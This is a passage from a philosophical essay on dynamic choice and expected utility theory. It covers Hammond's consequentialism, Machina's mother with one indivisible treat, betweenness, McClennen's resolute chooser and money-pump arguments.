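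If she maximised expected utility and preferred £1,000 to nothing, she would accept a small enough risk of death for the money. In fact, she never accepts any such risk. Her choices also change abruptly as the probabilities change. Suppose one lottery has a 50% chance of death and otherwise pays £1,000, while another has a slightly lower chance of death and otherwise pays nothing. She takes the safer lottery however small the difference in risk, but if the risks are equal, she takes only the one that pays.

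Hammond excludes this with a continuity premise. It applies to a sequence of trees that differ only in their probabilities, where those probabilities approach positive limits. If the agent permits a move in all the later trees of the sequence, she must also permit it in the limiting tree. With this premise added, her behaviour maximises expected utility, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. In this example, continuity determines whether money can compensate for a risk of death.

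The premises support the conclusions as follows.

| Conclusion | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent permits at least one option from every pair, and permitting both counts as indifference |
| Transitivity | Hammond's consequentialism, separability after the agent's own moves, and every arrangement of the three-option tree |
| Independence | Hammond's consequentialism, and separability after chance events with positive probability |
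| Expected utility | All of these, and continuity |

### Do all consistent choice rules need a ranking?

Hammond starts with behaviour at each node and derives a way of choosing between consequences. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, work in the other direction, starting with any rule for choosing from a set of gambles, where a gamble assigns a reward to each possible state of the world. They need no probabilities or utilities, and the rule may permit several gambles without treating them as equally good. They assume that the agent's decisions don't affect which state occurs.

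We apply the rule to a decision tree by listing every plan, working out the gamble each one leads to, and keeping the plans whose gambles the rule permits. The tree's shape cannot affect which gambles survive, because the rule is applied only to the list. Consequentialism therefore holds automatically, and only separability can fail. Huntley and Troffaes call a rule subtree perfect if solving the whole tree and then restricting the solution to a subtree gives the same plans as solving the subtree alone. In their example, someone plans to refuse scones and then take ice cream instead of cake. If this is her only permitted plan, subtree perfectness requires that ice cream also be her only permitted option in a new choice between ice cream and cake.

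They prove that a rule of this kind is subtree perfect in every tree if and only if it meets three conditions. The rule must choose by a total preorder, which is a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties. It must also satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle, and it must treat two gambles alike if they have the same outcome in every state that is still possible. So for rules that choose between whole plans by their gambles, subtree perfection in every tree requires a complete ranking, even without probabilities.

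Kay's preferences have the same structure as a counterexample Huntley and Troffaes use. When the seven-day holiday is available at the first move, her rule permits her to take it or to go on and take the course. The only permitted plan that reaches the later node therefore ends with the course. If she solves the later choice separately, her rule permits both the course and the six-day holiday. The two solutions differ, so her rule is not subtree perfect.

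But her plan never requires her to do something she would reject at the later node. Huntley and Troffaes show that this weaker kind of agreement, in which every permitted plan remains permitted in each subtree it reaches, does not require a complete ranking. Backward induction, which solves a tree from its end and discards rejected plans along the way, does not require one either. One rule compatible with both permits any plan that maximises expected gain under at least one of several plausible probability distributions.

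Whether dynamic consistency requires completeness therefore depends on how closely Kay's later choices must match her plan. She can keep the gap in her preferences if consistency only requires that she have no reason to abandon the plan, but not if the plan must also be the only course she would accept at the later node, because she has no preference that would stop her from switching to the six-day holiday. A money pump aimed at unranked options is designed to exploit the possibility of such a switch.

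Huntley and Troffaes's result also does not rule out rules that select moves node by node rather than choose from a list of plans. They cite a proposal by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld in which an agent works backwards and treats a later node with several permitted options as a chance event about which she is completely ignorant. This can satisfy separability without a complete ranking. But for Kay, it could permit the six-day holiday in one tree and exclude it in the other, so she would give up Hammond's consequentialism instead.

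### Consequences that include the past

Some of Hammond's critics deny that the consequences of an act settle whether it is right. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen accepted that we can describe consequences broadly enough to include the value of an action and the harm of violating a right, but he held that evaluating those consequences might still not settle how to judge the act. Hammond replies that if the judgement depends on anything else, we can count that as a consequence too. He would rather argue about which consequences are ethically relevant than about whether to judge by consequences at all.

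Consequences can also be enlarged to include events that never happen. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* considers someone whose preferences depend on whether Barbara would have started shouting in a situation that does not arise. He is a consequentialist only if consequences include what Barbara would have done as well as what people actually do. Similarly, the consequences for an agent who cares about the prize she would have won with an orange ball could include that prize.

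Because the domain is unrestricted, this reply assumes more than it appears to. The proof of transitivity needs the same three consequences in three different arrangements, and most agents will never face most of the trees that the premise covers. Hammond answered this concern when he told Mongin that the domain need only contain the trees used in the proof. He considers a theory that covers fewer trees inadequate, just as majority rule is inadequate for social choice because it works only for some combinations of voters' preferences. He also holds that a complete theory should handle purely hypothetical problems.

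This is a reasonable answer when the missing trees are merely rare. An agent who can choose among tea, coffee and cocoa in one order could easily face them in another. The answer works less well when a consequence includes its own history. Suppose one of Kay's consequences is "taking the course after turning down a seventh day at the beach". A path can end in this consequence only if it gave her the chance to turn down the seventh day. The tree that starts with a choice between the course and the two holidays therefore ends in different consequences from the tree that starts with the seven-day holiday. Because the two trees have different feasible sets, consequentialism does not require them to have the same chosen set, and the proof that Kay's behaviour is inconsistent fails.

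Hammond's two replies therefore work against each other. If he includes more history in consequences to accommodate his critics, fewer of the trees in his proof are possible. If he leaves history out, he has all the trees he needs, but separability and consequentialism then rule out the concern for the past that his critics defend. The theorem is persuasive only for consequences that the agent could reach by different routes and would value equally whichever she took.

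### Predictably regrettable consequences

In his later restatement, Hammond replaces consistent behaviour with the avoidance of regret. He takes his model from the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that his own answers to Allais's choices violated independence. Savage compared his situation to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, raising the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. On reflection, the man sees that ordering the radio would be a mistake, because he would not pay $93.85 for one if he already owned the car.

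Regret here applies to mistakes that the agent could have recognised before she acted. It does not cover the disappointment of someone who made a good bet and lost, or an emotion that the agent would include among the consequences. Hammond contrasts this with a proposal by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls behaviour irrational if the agent would want to change it after someone explained the analysis to her. On Gilboa's view, a person who understands independence and is still happy to violate it may be rational. Hammond's test depends on regrettable consequences instead of regrettable axioms.

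Hammond starts with the agent's judgements about which option in each pair, if either, she would regret choosing. He calls these judgements "prerational" if they meet two conditions. First, they can be extended to larger feasible sets so that every set has at least one option she would not regret. Second, some rule for behaviour in all finite trees leads at every node to exactly the feasible consequences she would not regret. He proves that judgements are prerational if and only if they form complete and transitive rankings that satisfy independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. With continuity and some further conditions on how preferences relate to states of the world, the agent maximises expected utility with non-zero subjective probabilities.

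The new vocabulary makes the theorem easier to motivate, but the earlier objections still apply. The domain is still unrestricted. If the agent would regret neither option in a pair, Hammond still counts her as indifferent. Because the test applies at every node and depends only on what remains feasible there, it already includes both separability and consequentialism.

In Raiffa's rich tree, the agent with the squaring rule reverses her preference after a white ball, so she will find either option regrettable by her preferences before the draw or by those after it. Hammond treats this as a fault in her preferences. But she can avoid regret by her original standard if she keeps to her plan and continues to count the risk she faced before the draw. To show that she is mistaken, Hammond has to show that she should ignore that risk after the draw. Savage's buyer accepts the equivalent step about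 his radio because he agrees that its price should matter by itself, but a defender of Allais's pattern does not agree that what happens after a white ball should be judged by itself.

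## Machina's mother with one treat

An agent who keeps both Allais's pattern and her plans has to take a risk into account after it is over, and Hammond sees no reason why she should. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which doing so seems natural. A mother has two children, Ann and Ben, and one treat that she cannot divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. She tosses the coin and Ann wins. Ben then asks for another toss, because his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the treat.

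The mother's preference violates independence. If she doesn't mind which child gets the treat, she should be indifferent between "Ann on heads, Ann on tails" and "Ann on heads, Ben on tails". She prefers the coin toss because it gives both children a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain such preferences by supposing that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that half a chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat. A simple ranking of this kind adds the square roots of the children's chances:

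V = √(Ann's chance) + √(Ben's chance)

V is 1 if the mother gives the treat to one child outright, and √½ + √½, or about 1.414, if she tosses a fair coin. Any other division of the chances gives a lower V than the fair toss. If neither child gets the treat, V is 0.

### Why she refuses a second toss

Suppose the mother applies this ranking afresh after Ann wins. She compares 1 for giving Ann the treat with 1.414 for another toss, so she tosses again. She faces the same comparison after every toss, so she goes on tossing for ever and neither child gets the treat, which is the result she ranked last.

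A deadline would stop the tossing without solving the problem. If bedtime leaves time for only five tosses, the mother ignores the first four results and goes by the fifth. If she also has the slightest preference for Ann, she ignores the fifth as well, because a coin that has already landed can no longer make the choice fair. A sophisticated chooser would foresee this and give Ann the treat without tossing the coin.

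Machina's mother refuses the second toss because Ben has already had his chance. If she planned from the start to toss again whenever Ann won, Ann's chance would be 1/4 and Ben's 3/4. That plan is worth √¼ + √¾, or about 1.366, which is less than the 1.414 for a single toss. Bradley and Stefánsson give the same reason for refusing. They also mention that the treat is Ann's once she has won, and they think this second reason is compatible with the first.

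The calculation assumes that Ben would have got the treat on tails. If the mother had planned to toss again whichever way the first coin landed, each child's chance would still be 1/2, and she would be right to toss again. So she has to know what she would have done if the coin had landed tails before she can decide whether to toss again.

### The rule and why it works

Let V be the agent's ranking of lotteries at the start. Suppose she had probability p of reaching the node where she now stands, and that the chance branches she missed would have led to lottery z if she had followed her plan there. Machina's rule tells her to choose the available option x that maximises

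V(px + (1 − p)z)

Only branches that chance closed off go into z, because an agent who turned down an option ran no risk of getting it afterwards. Machina describes the earlier risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed" rather than irrelevant. Lotito explains that the agent at the node therefore faces some of the lotteries she faced at the start, whereas Hammond's agent would face new ones.

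This rule makes the agent dynamically consistent whatever V is. Suppose her best plan leads to x* from this node and to z otherwise, so the whole plan is worth V(px* + (1 − p)z). If another option x at the node scored higher by the rule, then a plan that led to x here and was otherwise the same would have been better than her best plan, which is impossible. So when she reaches the node, no option there scores higher than x*.

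In Raiffa's trees, p is 0.11 and z is the prize for an orange ball. After a white ball, the rule therefore gives A and B the same values as before the draw. So the agent with the squaring rule takes A in the rich tree (1 against 0.9901) and B in the poor tree (0.02 against 0.0121), as she planned.

Lotito considers this model substantially equivalent to McClennen's resolute choice. Machina's agent and the resolute agent make the same choices here, but Machina's agent consults her plan only to work out what she risked, not out of loyalty to it.

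The proof does not use independence. It does not use completeness either, because it requires only that no available plan was better than the one the agent adopted. An agent with gaps in her preferences, such as Kay, could follow the rule without ever finding a reason to abandon her plan, although the rule would not always give her a reason to stick to it. Machina's agent has a complete ranking of lotteries only because Machina assumes one.

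### How far back the record goes

Machina's rule does not settle where the record of past risks should start, which was Hammond's worry about letting the past count. If V ranks whole lives, nobody could keep the record, because p is the probability, judged at birth, that the agent would ever reach this node, and z covers every other way her life could have gone.

Even if she could keep a long record, it would change her choices. Suppose the agent with the squaring rule had only a 1% chance of reaching her present node, and the branches she missed offered an even chance of $5 million or nothing. Compared with getting nothing at the node, taking A adds 0.0100 to V, and taking B adds 0.0182. These gains are in almost the same ratio as the expected utilities of A and B, 1 and 1.818. When the chance of reaching the node is small, her choice there changes the whole lottery only slightly, and if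 V is smooth, the effects of small changes nearly add up, as expected utilities do.

The agent therefore behaves at this node almost like an expected utility maximiser, although her utility function depends on what she missed. If we now offer her Allais's two choices, she takes the riskier option both times. If the missed branches would all have paid $1 million, she takes the safer option both times. She doesn't show Allais's pattern in either case. Border and Segal (1994) reached a similar conclusion in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*.

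A defender of Allais's pattern will want to count only recent risks. She can point out that people's tastes often settle how much of the past matters. What someone wants for dinner today depends on what she ate yesterday but not on what she ate last year, and nobody expects her to justify this with a principle. But a taste for variety that fades in this way is part of one unchanging ranking of sequences of meals. If an agent stops counting a risk at midnight, her ranking of lotteries changes at midnight, and a plan she made at noon for the next morning may fail. She also has to treat yesterday's risks as separable from today's, after denying that the draw of a ball is separable from what follows it.

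The mother's record of the past has a natural starting point, which a general aversion to risk does not provide. She cares whether each child had a fair chance of this treat, so her record starts when the treat appears and ends when someone eats it. If she wants to be fair over a whole month, she has to remember a month of treats. She never has to remember the risks in the rest of her life, because they don't affect whether the coin was fair to Ben.

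### Paying not to know

The decision theorist Peter Wakker objected in 1988 that agents who violate independence will sometimes avoid free information. The sophisticated chooser in the rich tree does this when she offers $9,900 to make a binding choice before the draw. But an agent who follows Machina's rule would not pay, because she can plan to do the same thing whatever news she hears, and the rule ensures that she will follow the plan. Her best plan with the news is therefore at least as good as her best plan without it.

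This reply covers only news that arrives after she has made a plan. Suppose the coin has landed under a cup and the mother has not yet decided which child gets the treat on heads. She should decide before she looks, because afterwards she can't use that toss to give the children equal chances. Bradley and Stefánsson think it is reasonable to avoid information in this way. They agree with Siniscalchi that "information aversion" is a misleading name for it, since the agent doesn't dislike information and avoids it only when it would interfere with her goal. If it is permissible to care about fair chances, they argue, it begs the question to count this behaviour against her.

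### The treat won fairly

Many philosophers would say that the mother never violated expected utility theory. On their view, "Ann wins the treat in a fair toss" and "Ann's mother just gives it to her" are different outcomes, and we create a false paradox by treating them as the same.

With the numbers above, we can assign a utility of 1.414 to either child winning the treat fairly and 1 to either child simply being given it. A fair toss then has an expected utility of 1.414, so the mother prefers it to handing over the treat. After Ann wins, giving her the treat brings about a fair win, which has a utility of 1.414. If the mother tosses again, the winner will have won an unfair contest with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and we can assign that a utility of 1.366. She therefore refuses the second toss. She maximises expected utility and satisfies separability, because the outcomes she chooses between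 include what happened before.

The same method works for any agent who ranks lotteries by a numerical value V. We pair each outcome with the lottery L it came from and give the pair the utility V(L). Every pair from L then has the same utility, so the expected utility of L is also V(L). This one line of algebra turns Allais's pattern into an expected utility ranking.

*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) describes a subtler version for rank-dependent rules. For a risk-averse agent, the lowest prize in a gamble is worth more than the same prize for sure, because the gamble also gave her a chance of something better, and the highest prize is worth less, because she was lucky to get it. Take Allais's gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. One such assignment gives utilities of 0.2 to the $5 million, 1.09 to the $1 million and 0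 to getting nothing. The expected utility is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.89 × 1.09 = 0.9901, as the squaring rule requires. Assigning 0.9901 to all three outcomes gives the same expected utility.

We cannot work out from the agent's choices which assignment is correct, because no prize from this gamble can ever come without the rest of the gamble. For the same reason, independence no longer rules out any preferences. To test it on the outcome "Ann wins a fair toss", we would have to offer that outcome for sure or mix it with others in new proportions, which we cannot do because a toss Ann is sure to win isn't fair.

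Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find that redescribing the options also makes a condition on choice empty in an example of Sen's. A polite guest who is offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but she takes the smallest when only the two smaller slices are on offer. No ranking of slices by size fits both choices. Redescribing each slice by its place on the menu, such as "the largest slice" or "the next-to-largest slice", removes the conflict. But the two menus then no longer have the right options in common, so the condition she seemed to violate, which concerns what happens when a menu shrinks, doesn't apply to them.

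If we put no limit on how outcomes can be redescribed, every agent maximises some utility function over histories. We can assign a utility of 1 to each history in which the agent makes the moves it actually makes, and 0 to every other. The mother who tosses coins forever then gets the highest possible utility, and so does the addict who starts taking the drug intending to stop.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts this conclusion. He argues that, for any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and behaving that way is a good means to her goal. He considers the dispute largely verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they define utility over material goods and get a theory that could be false. Philosophers want to know how someone should pursue her goals, whatever they are, so they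 let utility cover everything she cares about.

As Schwarz reports, the philosopher John Broome allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The mother's distinction passes this test, since it is rational to prefer a fair procedure. The test does not settle the case of the rich tree, because the dispute there is about whether it is rational to care what an orange ball would have paid. Schwarz rejects the test for another reason. If someone irrationally prefers one of two outcomes that differ in no important way, and acts on that preference, Schwarz would say that her desire is at fault but that her choice serves it well.

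Baccelli and Mongin would rather judge each redescription by developing it into a full theory and checking what it implies. They try this on Allais's pattern, using existing theories of regret and disappointment, which let an agent's feelings about what she missed affect the value of what she gets. They conclude that such a theory can preserve the expected utility axiom or reproduce Allais's pattern, but not both.

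A redescription of the mother's choice can be testable if we fix it in advance. Suppose her outcomes record only which child gets the treat and what chances the two children had. We can then predict that she will accept a fair die as readily as a coin, refuse a loaded coin, and give the treat to whoever wins the first toss. She has a fixed ranking of histories, and her behaviour could show that we are wrong about it. The function that assigns 1 to whatever an agent does also ranks histories, but no behaviour could conflict with it.

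### Weaker forms of separability

Machina gives up separability after every chance event. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, ask how much of it an agent like his could keep. They agree that a missed prize may leave her disappointed or elated, and that this may affect her later choice. But if her best option is still available and she has gained no new ones, they see no reason for her to feel either. Under the condition they propose, weak consequentialism, if every option at a later node was available from the start and one of them is the lottery she originally judged best, she may choose it at that node.

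The agent with the squaring rule violates even this condition. She values a sure $1 million and a 70.7% chance of $5 million equally, at 1. Suppose she can take the million now or toss a coin. On tails she gets the gamble, and on heads she chooses between the gamble and the million. The weak condition allows her to take the million on heads. But a plan that gives her the million on heads and the gamble on tails is worth only about 0.854, so under Machina's rule she must refuse the million on heads. She therefore turns down an option that is still available and that she ranked joint best before the toss.

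Gul and Lantto also consider backward induction, which requires that the best choice at one node not depend on what the agent plans to do at another. In their example, a commuter is equally happy with two plans: to drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Under backward induction, she should be equally happy with a third plan, to drive if it rains and walk if it's sunny.

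They prove that this requirement and the weak condition are equivalent for an agent who prefers better chances of more money and whose ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous. Both hold exactly when her ranking satisfies betweenness, which means that if she is indifferent between two lotteries, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Both also hold exactly when she maximises expected utility within each tree, though her utility function may differ between trees. Betweenness is weaker than independence and permits some rankings with Allais's pattern, so an agent can keep part of separability without satisfying expected utility theory.

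Machina's mother violates betweenness, because she is indifferent between giving the treat to Ann and giving it to Ben but prefers a coin toss to either. She breaks the weak condition when Ben complains, because she refuses a fair toss that was the best lottery at the start and is still available. She also can't solve her decision tree one node at a time. She is equally happy to give the treat to Ann on heads and Ben on tails, or to Ben on heads and Ann on tails, but if she combines "Ann on heads" with "Ann on tails", Ben has no chance. Gul and Lantto set her case aside in a footnote because it concerns fairness in allocating an indivisible prize and may matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. If they are right, the example is a poor model for Allais's pattern; otherwise, their weak condition is still too strong.

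Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, keep both dynamic consistency and separability but require them only in the tree at hand, and they let the agent care about the order in which she learns things. They add a condition called sequential consistency, which says that if she evaluates each stage with a rule from a certain family, such as the rank-dependent rules, she must also evaluate whole plans with a rule from that family. Someone who finds the axioms behind those rules convincing would not want to violate them simply by working through a tree.

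They find that rank-dependent and betweenness rules can then depart from expected utility in at most one stage. For example, Raiffa's agent could use expected utility for the draw of the ball and the squaring rule only for the gamble that follows it. In the rich tree, planning to take B would be worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.653, or about 1.07, and planning to take A would be worth 1, so she would plan to take B and would still want it after a white ball. The restriction does not apply to rules that evaluate each option by its lowest expected utility across several probability distributions. These rules can satisfy all of Sarin and Wakker's conditions without reducing to expected utility at any stage.

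### From the treat to the urn

Bradley and Stefánsson test the case for fairness on a harder version of the mother's problem. Suppose the mother can either give the whole treat to a cousin or toss a coin between Ann and Ben, in which case the winner gets slightly less than a whole treat. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. But once Ann has won, giving the treat to the cousin would do slightly more good than giving it to Ann. If the toss has no value once it is over, the mother should now switch to the cousin. If she foresees this, she has no reason to toss the coin.

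One reply is that people use coins fairly all the time. Tossing a coin benefits both Ann and Ben by giving each a chance, and the mother would destroy that benefit if she ignored the result. So if Ann wins the toss, the mother has a reason to give her the treat, and can predict that she will. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this reasoning wise choice, because the agent foresees her later choice, as a sophisticated chooser does, and finds that she will stick to her plan. The mother violates separability if the outcomes include only who gets how much, but not if they also include the chances each child had. In that case, we must describe the outcomes the same way when she makes the whole choice at once.

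The mother's choice after the toss can affect whether Ann and Ben benefited from it. If she was always going to give the treat to the cousin, they never had a chance of getting it, whatever the coin did. Following the result is part of what makes the toss fair, so she still has that reason to follow it after the coin lands.

Bradley and Stefánsson do not think this defence extends to Allais's pattern. They suppose that someone shows the pattern because she wants to eliminate risk, or to avoid the regret of ending up with nothing when she could have had a sure million. After a white ball, she can do both by taking A, whatever an orange ball would have paid. They conclude that she should plan to take A in both the rich and poor trees, and then do so. She keeps separability but gives up reduction, because she would still choose the chance of $5 million if the poor tree were a single draw.

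The agent with the squaring rule cannot take exactly this advice, because she prefers B after a white ball. If she gave up reduction, she would take B in both trees. But Bradley and Stefánsson's main point applies to her too. Ben's mother should now give the treat to Ann because Ben lost the toss and a second toss would be unfair to Ann, whereas nobody gains a claim on the agent when she fails to draw an orange ball. To take A after a white ball in the rich tree and B in the poor one, she needs some other reason to care about the million dollars she didn't win.

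## McClennen's resolute chooser

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended the agent who sticks to her plan. He accepted that someone with Allais's pattern must give up at least one condition that sounds reasonable, and he argued that giving up separability would harm her least. After a white ball in the rich tree, the resolute chooser takes the sure million because that was her plan. McClennen favored being this kind of agent because he thought it would leave her better off.

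### Three conditions on plans

Hammond's premises cover only what an agent does, not what she planned. The naive and sophisticated choosers make the same move in the rich tree, so they violate the premises in the same way. McClennen's conditions mention plans, so they can distinguish the two choosers. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* sets out these conditions roughly as follows.

| Condition | What it requires | Who gives it up in the rich tree |
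|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | If a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of it is acceptable at each node it leads to | The naive chooser, who plans A but finds only B acceptable after a white ball |
| Agreement between choosing at once and in stages | The agent plans for the same outcome whether she settles everything in one choice or has to make several | The sophisticated chooser, who plans B in the tree but would pick the sure million in a single choice |
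| Separability | The rest of a plan is acceptable at a node exactly when it would be acceptable as a new plan from there | The resolute chooser, who takes A after a white ball but would take B in a new problem |

Nobody with Allais's pattern can meet all three conditions. Suppose an agent accepts only A when her options are A and B. Now suppose she faces that choice with probability p and otherwise gets C. By separability, she still rejects B if she reaches the choice. By dynamic consistency, a plan to choose B is unacceptable, because she would reject B when she got there. Her only acceptable plan is therefore to choose A. By agreement, she must also take "A with probability p, otherwise C" over "B with probability p, otherwise C" in a single choice, as independence requires.

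The same steps work without the chance event. They show that an agent who rejects an option from a pair also rejects it from any larger menu that contains that pair. An agent with cyclic preferences would therefore have to reject every option on a menu made up of the options in the cycle.

This rules out cycles but not gaps in the ranking. Kay can meet all three conditions as the table words them, since her plan never requires anything she would reject later. To get a complete ranking, dynamic consistency must also hold in the other direction, so that anything acceptable at a node on an acceptable plan is part of some acceptable plan. Kay fails this stricter test, as she fails Huntley and Troffaes's subtree perfectness. With both directions required, the conditions can take the place of Hammond's premises. Verbeek cites McClennen's proof that an agent satisfies all three conditions if and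 only if her preferences meet the requirements of standard decision theory.

### What the resolute chooser saves

The sophisticated chooser in the rich tree is willing to pay to bind herself to A before the draw. If the price is $1,000, she ends up with $999,000, worth 0.999 to her, whatever colour the ball is. A resolute chooser with the same ranking of lotteries plans to take A, does so, and ends up with $1 million whatever colour the ball is.

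Decision theorists call the plan of paying dominated because another plan in the same tree leaves the agent better off however chance turns out. She has wasted $1,000, whatever one's attitude to risk. McClennen argues in *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, a chapter of his 1990 book, that agents who violate the ordering condition or independence need not end up with dominated plans, although those who choose naively typically can end up with them.

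*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, at first claimed that sophisticated choosers are safe from exploitation as well, because they never form a plan that they will later abandon and so nobody can charge them for changing course. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in a comment that a money pump, as usually defined, does not require a change of course. An agent is money-pumped if she knows the whole problem in advance and still pays for something she could have kept for free, and a sophisticated chooser sometimes does this. The essayist accepted the correction and added a note saying that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

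Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a money pump. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) counts someone as the victim of a money pump only if he pays a fee and returns to a position he has already faced. The agent who pays $1,000 to be bound is not a victim on that definition. But Jaffray also treats dominated plans as a fault, and her plan is dominated on any definition.

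In other trees, the agent pays *because* she looks ahead. In one of Verbeek's examples, a chooser wants to minimise her largest possible regret. She has three gambles, whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs, and she knows nothing about how likely the events are. Her regret in an event is the most that any gamble on offer would have paid, minus what her own gamble pays.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three on offer | Largest regret, only X and Z on offer |
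|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Y | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| Z | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

When all three options are available, she picks X. Her pairwise choices form a cycle: she picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a decision tree for agents with cycles like this. Suppose the regret chooser owns X. She can pay ten cents to leave with it. If she refuses, she can swap X for Y and leave. If she refuses that too, she can swap X for Z or keep X. Working backwards, she sees that she would take Z at the end, so she would take Y in the middle. Her first choice is therefore between Y and X minus ten cents, and she pays, even though she could have kept X without paying by refusing every offer.

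One could reply that refusing every offer was never open to her, because she would have taken Z at the end. Teddy Seidenfeld gives a similar defence of agents who violate independence. Gustafsson answers that only her cyclic preferences prevent her from counting on herself to keep X, and the argument is meant to criticise those preferences. McClennen would answer that keeping X *is* open to her, if she resolves to keep it.

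### Obeying a plan and preferring it

"Resolute" can describe two different agents. After a white ball, the first still prefers B, all things considered, but takes A because she has committed herself to it. The second now prefers A, because her preference takes into account her plan or the risk she ran. Both take A, but only the second acts on her present ranking, which must cover more than the options in front of her. Machina's agent is of the second kind.

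Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all. He argues that the agent who obeys is irrational to choose A if the descriptions of her outcomes include everything she cares about, because her preference for B then already takes all of it into account.

One reply, suggested by the philosopher David Gauthier, is that an agent may follow a plan if doing so is better for her than never having adopted it. In the rich tree, taking A is worth 1 after a white ball, while entering the draw without the plan was worth only 0.9901. But as Michael Bratman objects, she can no longer choose to enter without the plan once she reaches the node. Her alternative to A there is B, which she values at 1.653. Before the draw, Gauthier's comparison gives her a good reason to want to be resolute, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to take A afterwards.

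Gustafsson thinks resolving wouldn't make it impossible for her to do anything else, since in our experience of planning, people who have made up their minds can usually still change them. If a resolution did remove the branch to B, it would be a form of precommitment. The tree should then show it as a separate option at the start, and someone could charge her for taking it.

The agent who prefers to keep to her plan faces different objections. If she acquired this preference when she adopted the plan, she escapes the money pump by giving up the preferences that made her vulnerable to it, which is what people who use money pumps to criticise preferences think she should do. If she cared about keeping to her plans all along, we can include this in the outcomes, so that she chooses between "A, having kept to the plan" and "B, having abandoned it". Gustafsson considers it irrational to care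 about this for its own sake, because any reasons she had for adopting the plan have lapsed and the chance to have kept something for free is a sunk cost. But he accepts that Machina's mother can care whether a child got the treat fairly, because he thinks fairness can make a real difference to an outcome.

So his case against this second agent rests on a judgement about what is worth caring about, which he acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal decision theory. The regret chooser makes that judgement look less secure. Verbeek argues that regret compares what she gets with what she could have had if she had chosen otherwise. When she chooses between X and Z, Y still belongs in the comparison, even though she has already turned it down. X is therefore still best by her own standard, and she keeps to her plan without valuing plans for their own sake. Someone who thinks regret over lost options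 is irrational won't be persuaded, but they would be objecting to regret rather than to resoluteness.

*On The Independence Axiom* offers another agent who is supposed to avoid both sets of objections. She maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth, an aim taken from ergodicity economics. The essay argues that she never acts against her preference or changes it, because she only ever cares about the whole course of her wealth. One commenter pointed out that this doesn't make her resolute, since every dynamically consistent agent keeps to its plan, including an expected utility maximiser. To show that she gives up separability, the essay would need a node where she follows her plan even though a fresh evaluation would favour something else, and it doesn't provide one.

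### Are gambles ends or means?

The objection to acting against one's preference depends on the assumption that an agent's preference between two gambles reflects what she is trying to achieve. The philosopher Johanna Thoma questions this assumption in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). Instrumental rationality is taking good means to one's ends, so we can't criticise the agent in the rich tree until we know which of her attitudes define her ends.

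If her ends include her preferences between the gambles now open to her, she serves them by taking B after a white ball. She would have chosen differently in a single draw, but that choice served the ends she had then. If her ends are instead set by the preferences she still has between the whole lotteries she faced at the start, she serves them by taking A, and nothing requires her to treat the node as a new problem. If both sets of preferences count, she has to compromise between them. The argument for independence needs her to have an instrumental reason to satisfy separability and agreement *together*, and she has none in any of these cases.

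That leaves the view that only attitudes to outcomes count. Thoma thinks that anyone who wants general principles for choice under uncertainty should start from this view. If a liking for certainty could be an end in itself, and were strong enough, someone could rationally take a sure $1 over a gamble that pays either $2 or $3. But if only outcomes matter, people have considerable freedom in how they can rationally pursue them. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. Giving up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100 seems a reasonable way for him to pursue cookies, and so does keeping the 40.

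On this view, we can criticise the agent who pays $1,000 to bind herself, because she ends up with less money whatever happens. She can avoid this without changing her preferences, by refusing to pay and then taking A even though she would rather have B. She then acts against a preference about means but gives up none of her ends.

I think this is the best available answer to the charge that resolute choice is irrational, but it does not help the addict, whose preference at n1 is between two outcomes. Thoma agrees that in such cases of temptation, acting against one's present preference seems instrumentally irrational. The answer also weakens McClennen's own argument. If the agent's preference for B after a white ball is not an end, neither was her preference for A before the draw, so getting the lottery she ranked first is not an achievement in itself. The pragmatic argument is then only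 that resolute choice saves her $1,000, which she could also save by refusing to pay and then taking B.

### Does success justify a way of choosing?

McClennen argues that resolute choice is rational because resolute agents do better. Verbeek denies that success is either necessary or sufficient for rationality. He compares a rational plan to a rational belief. A belief can be well supported but false, or true but badly supported, and he thinks a good way of planning can likewise lead to a bad result.

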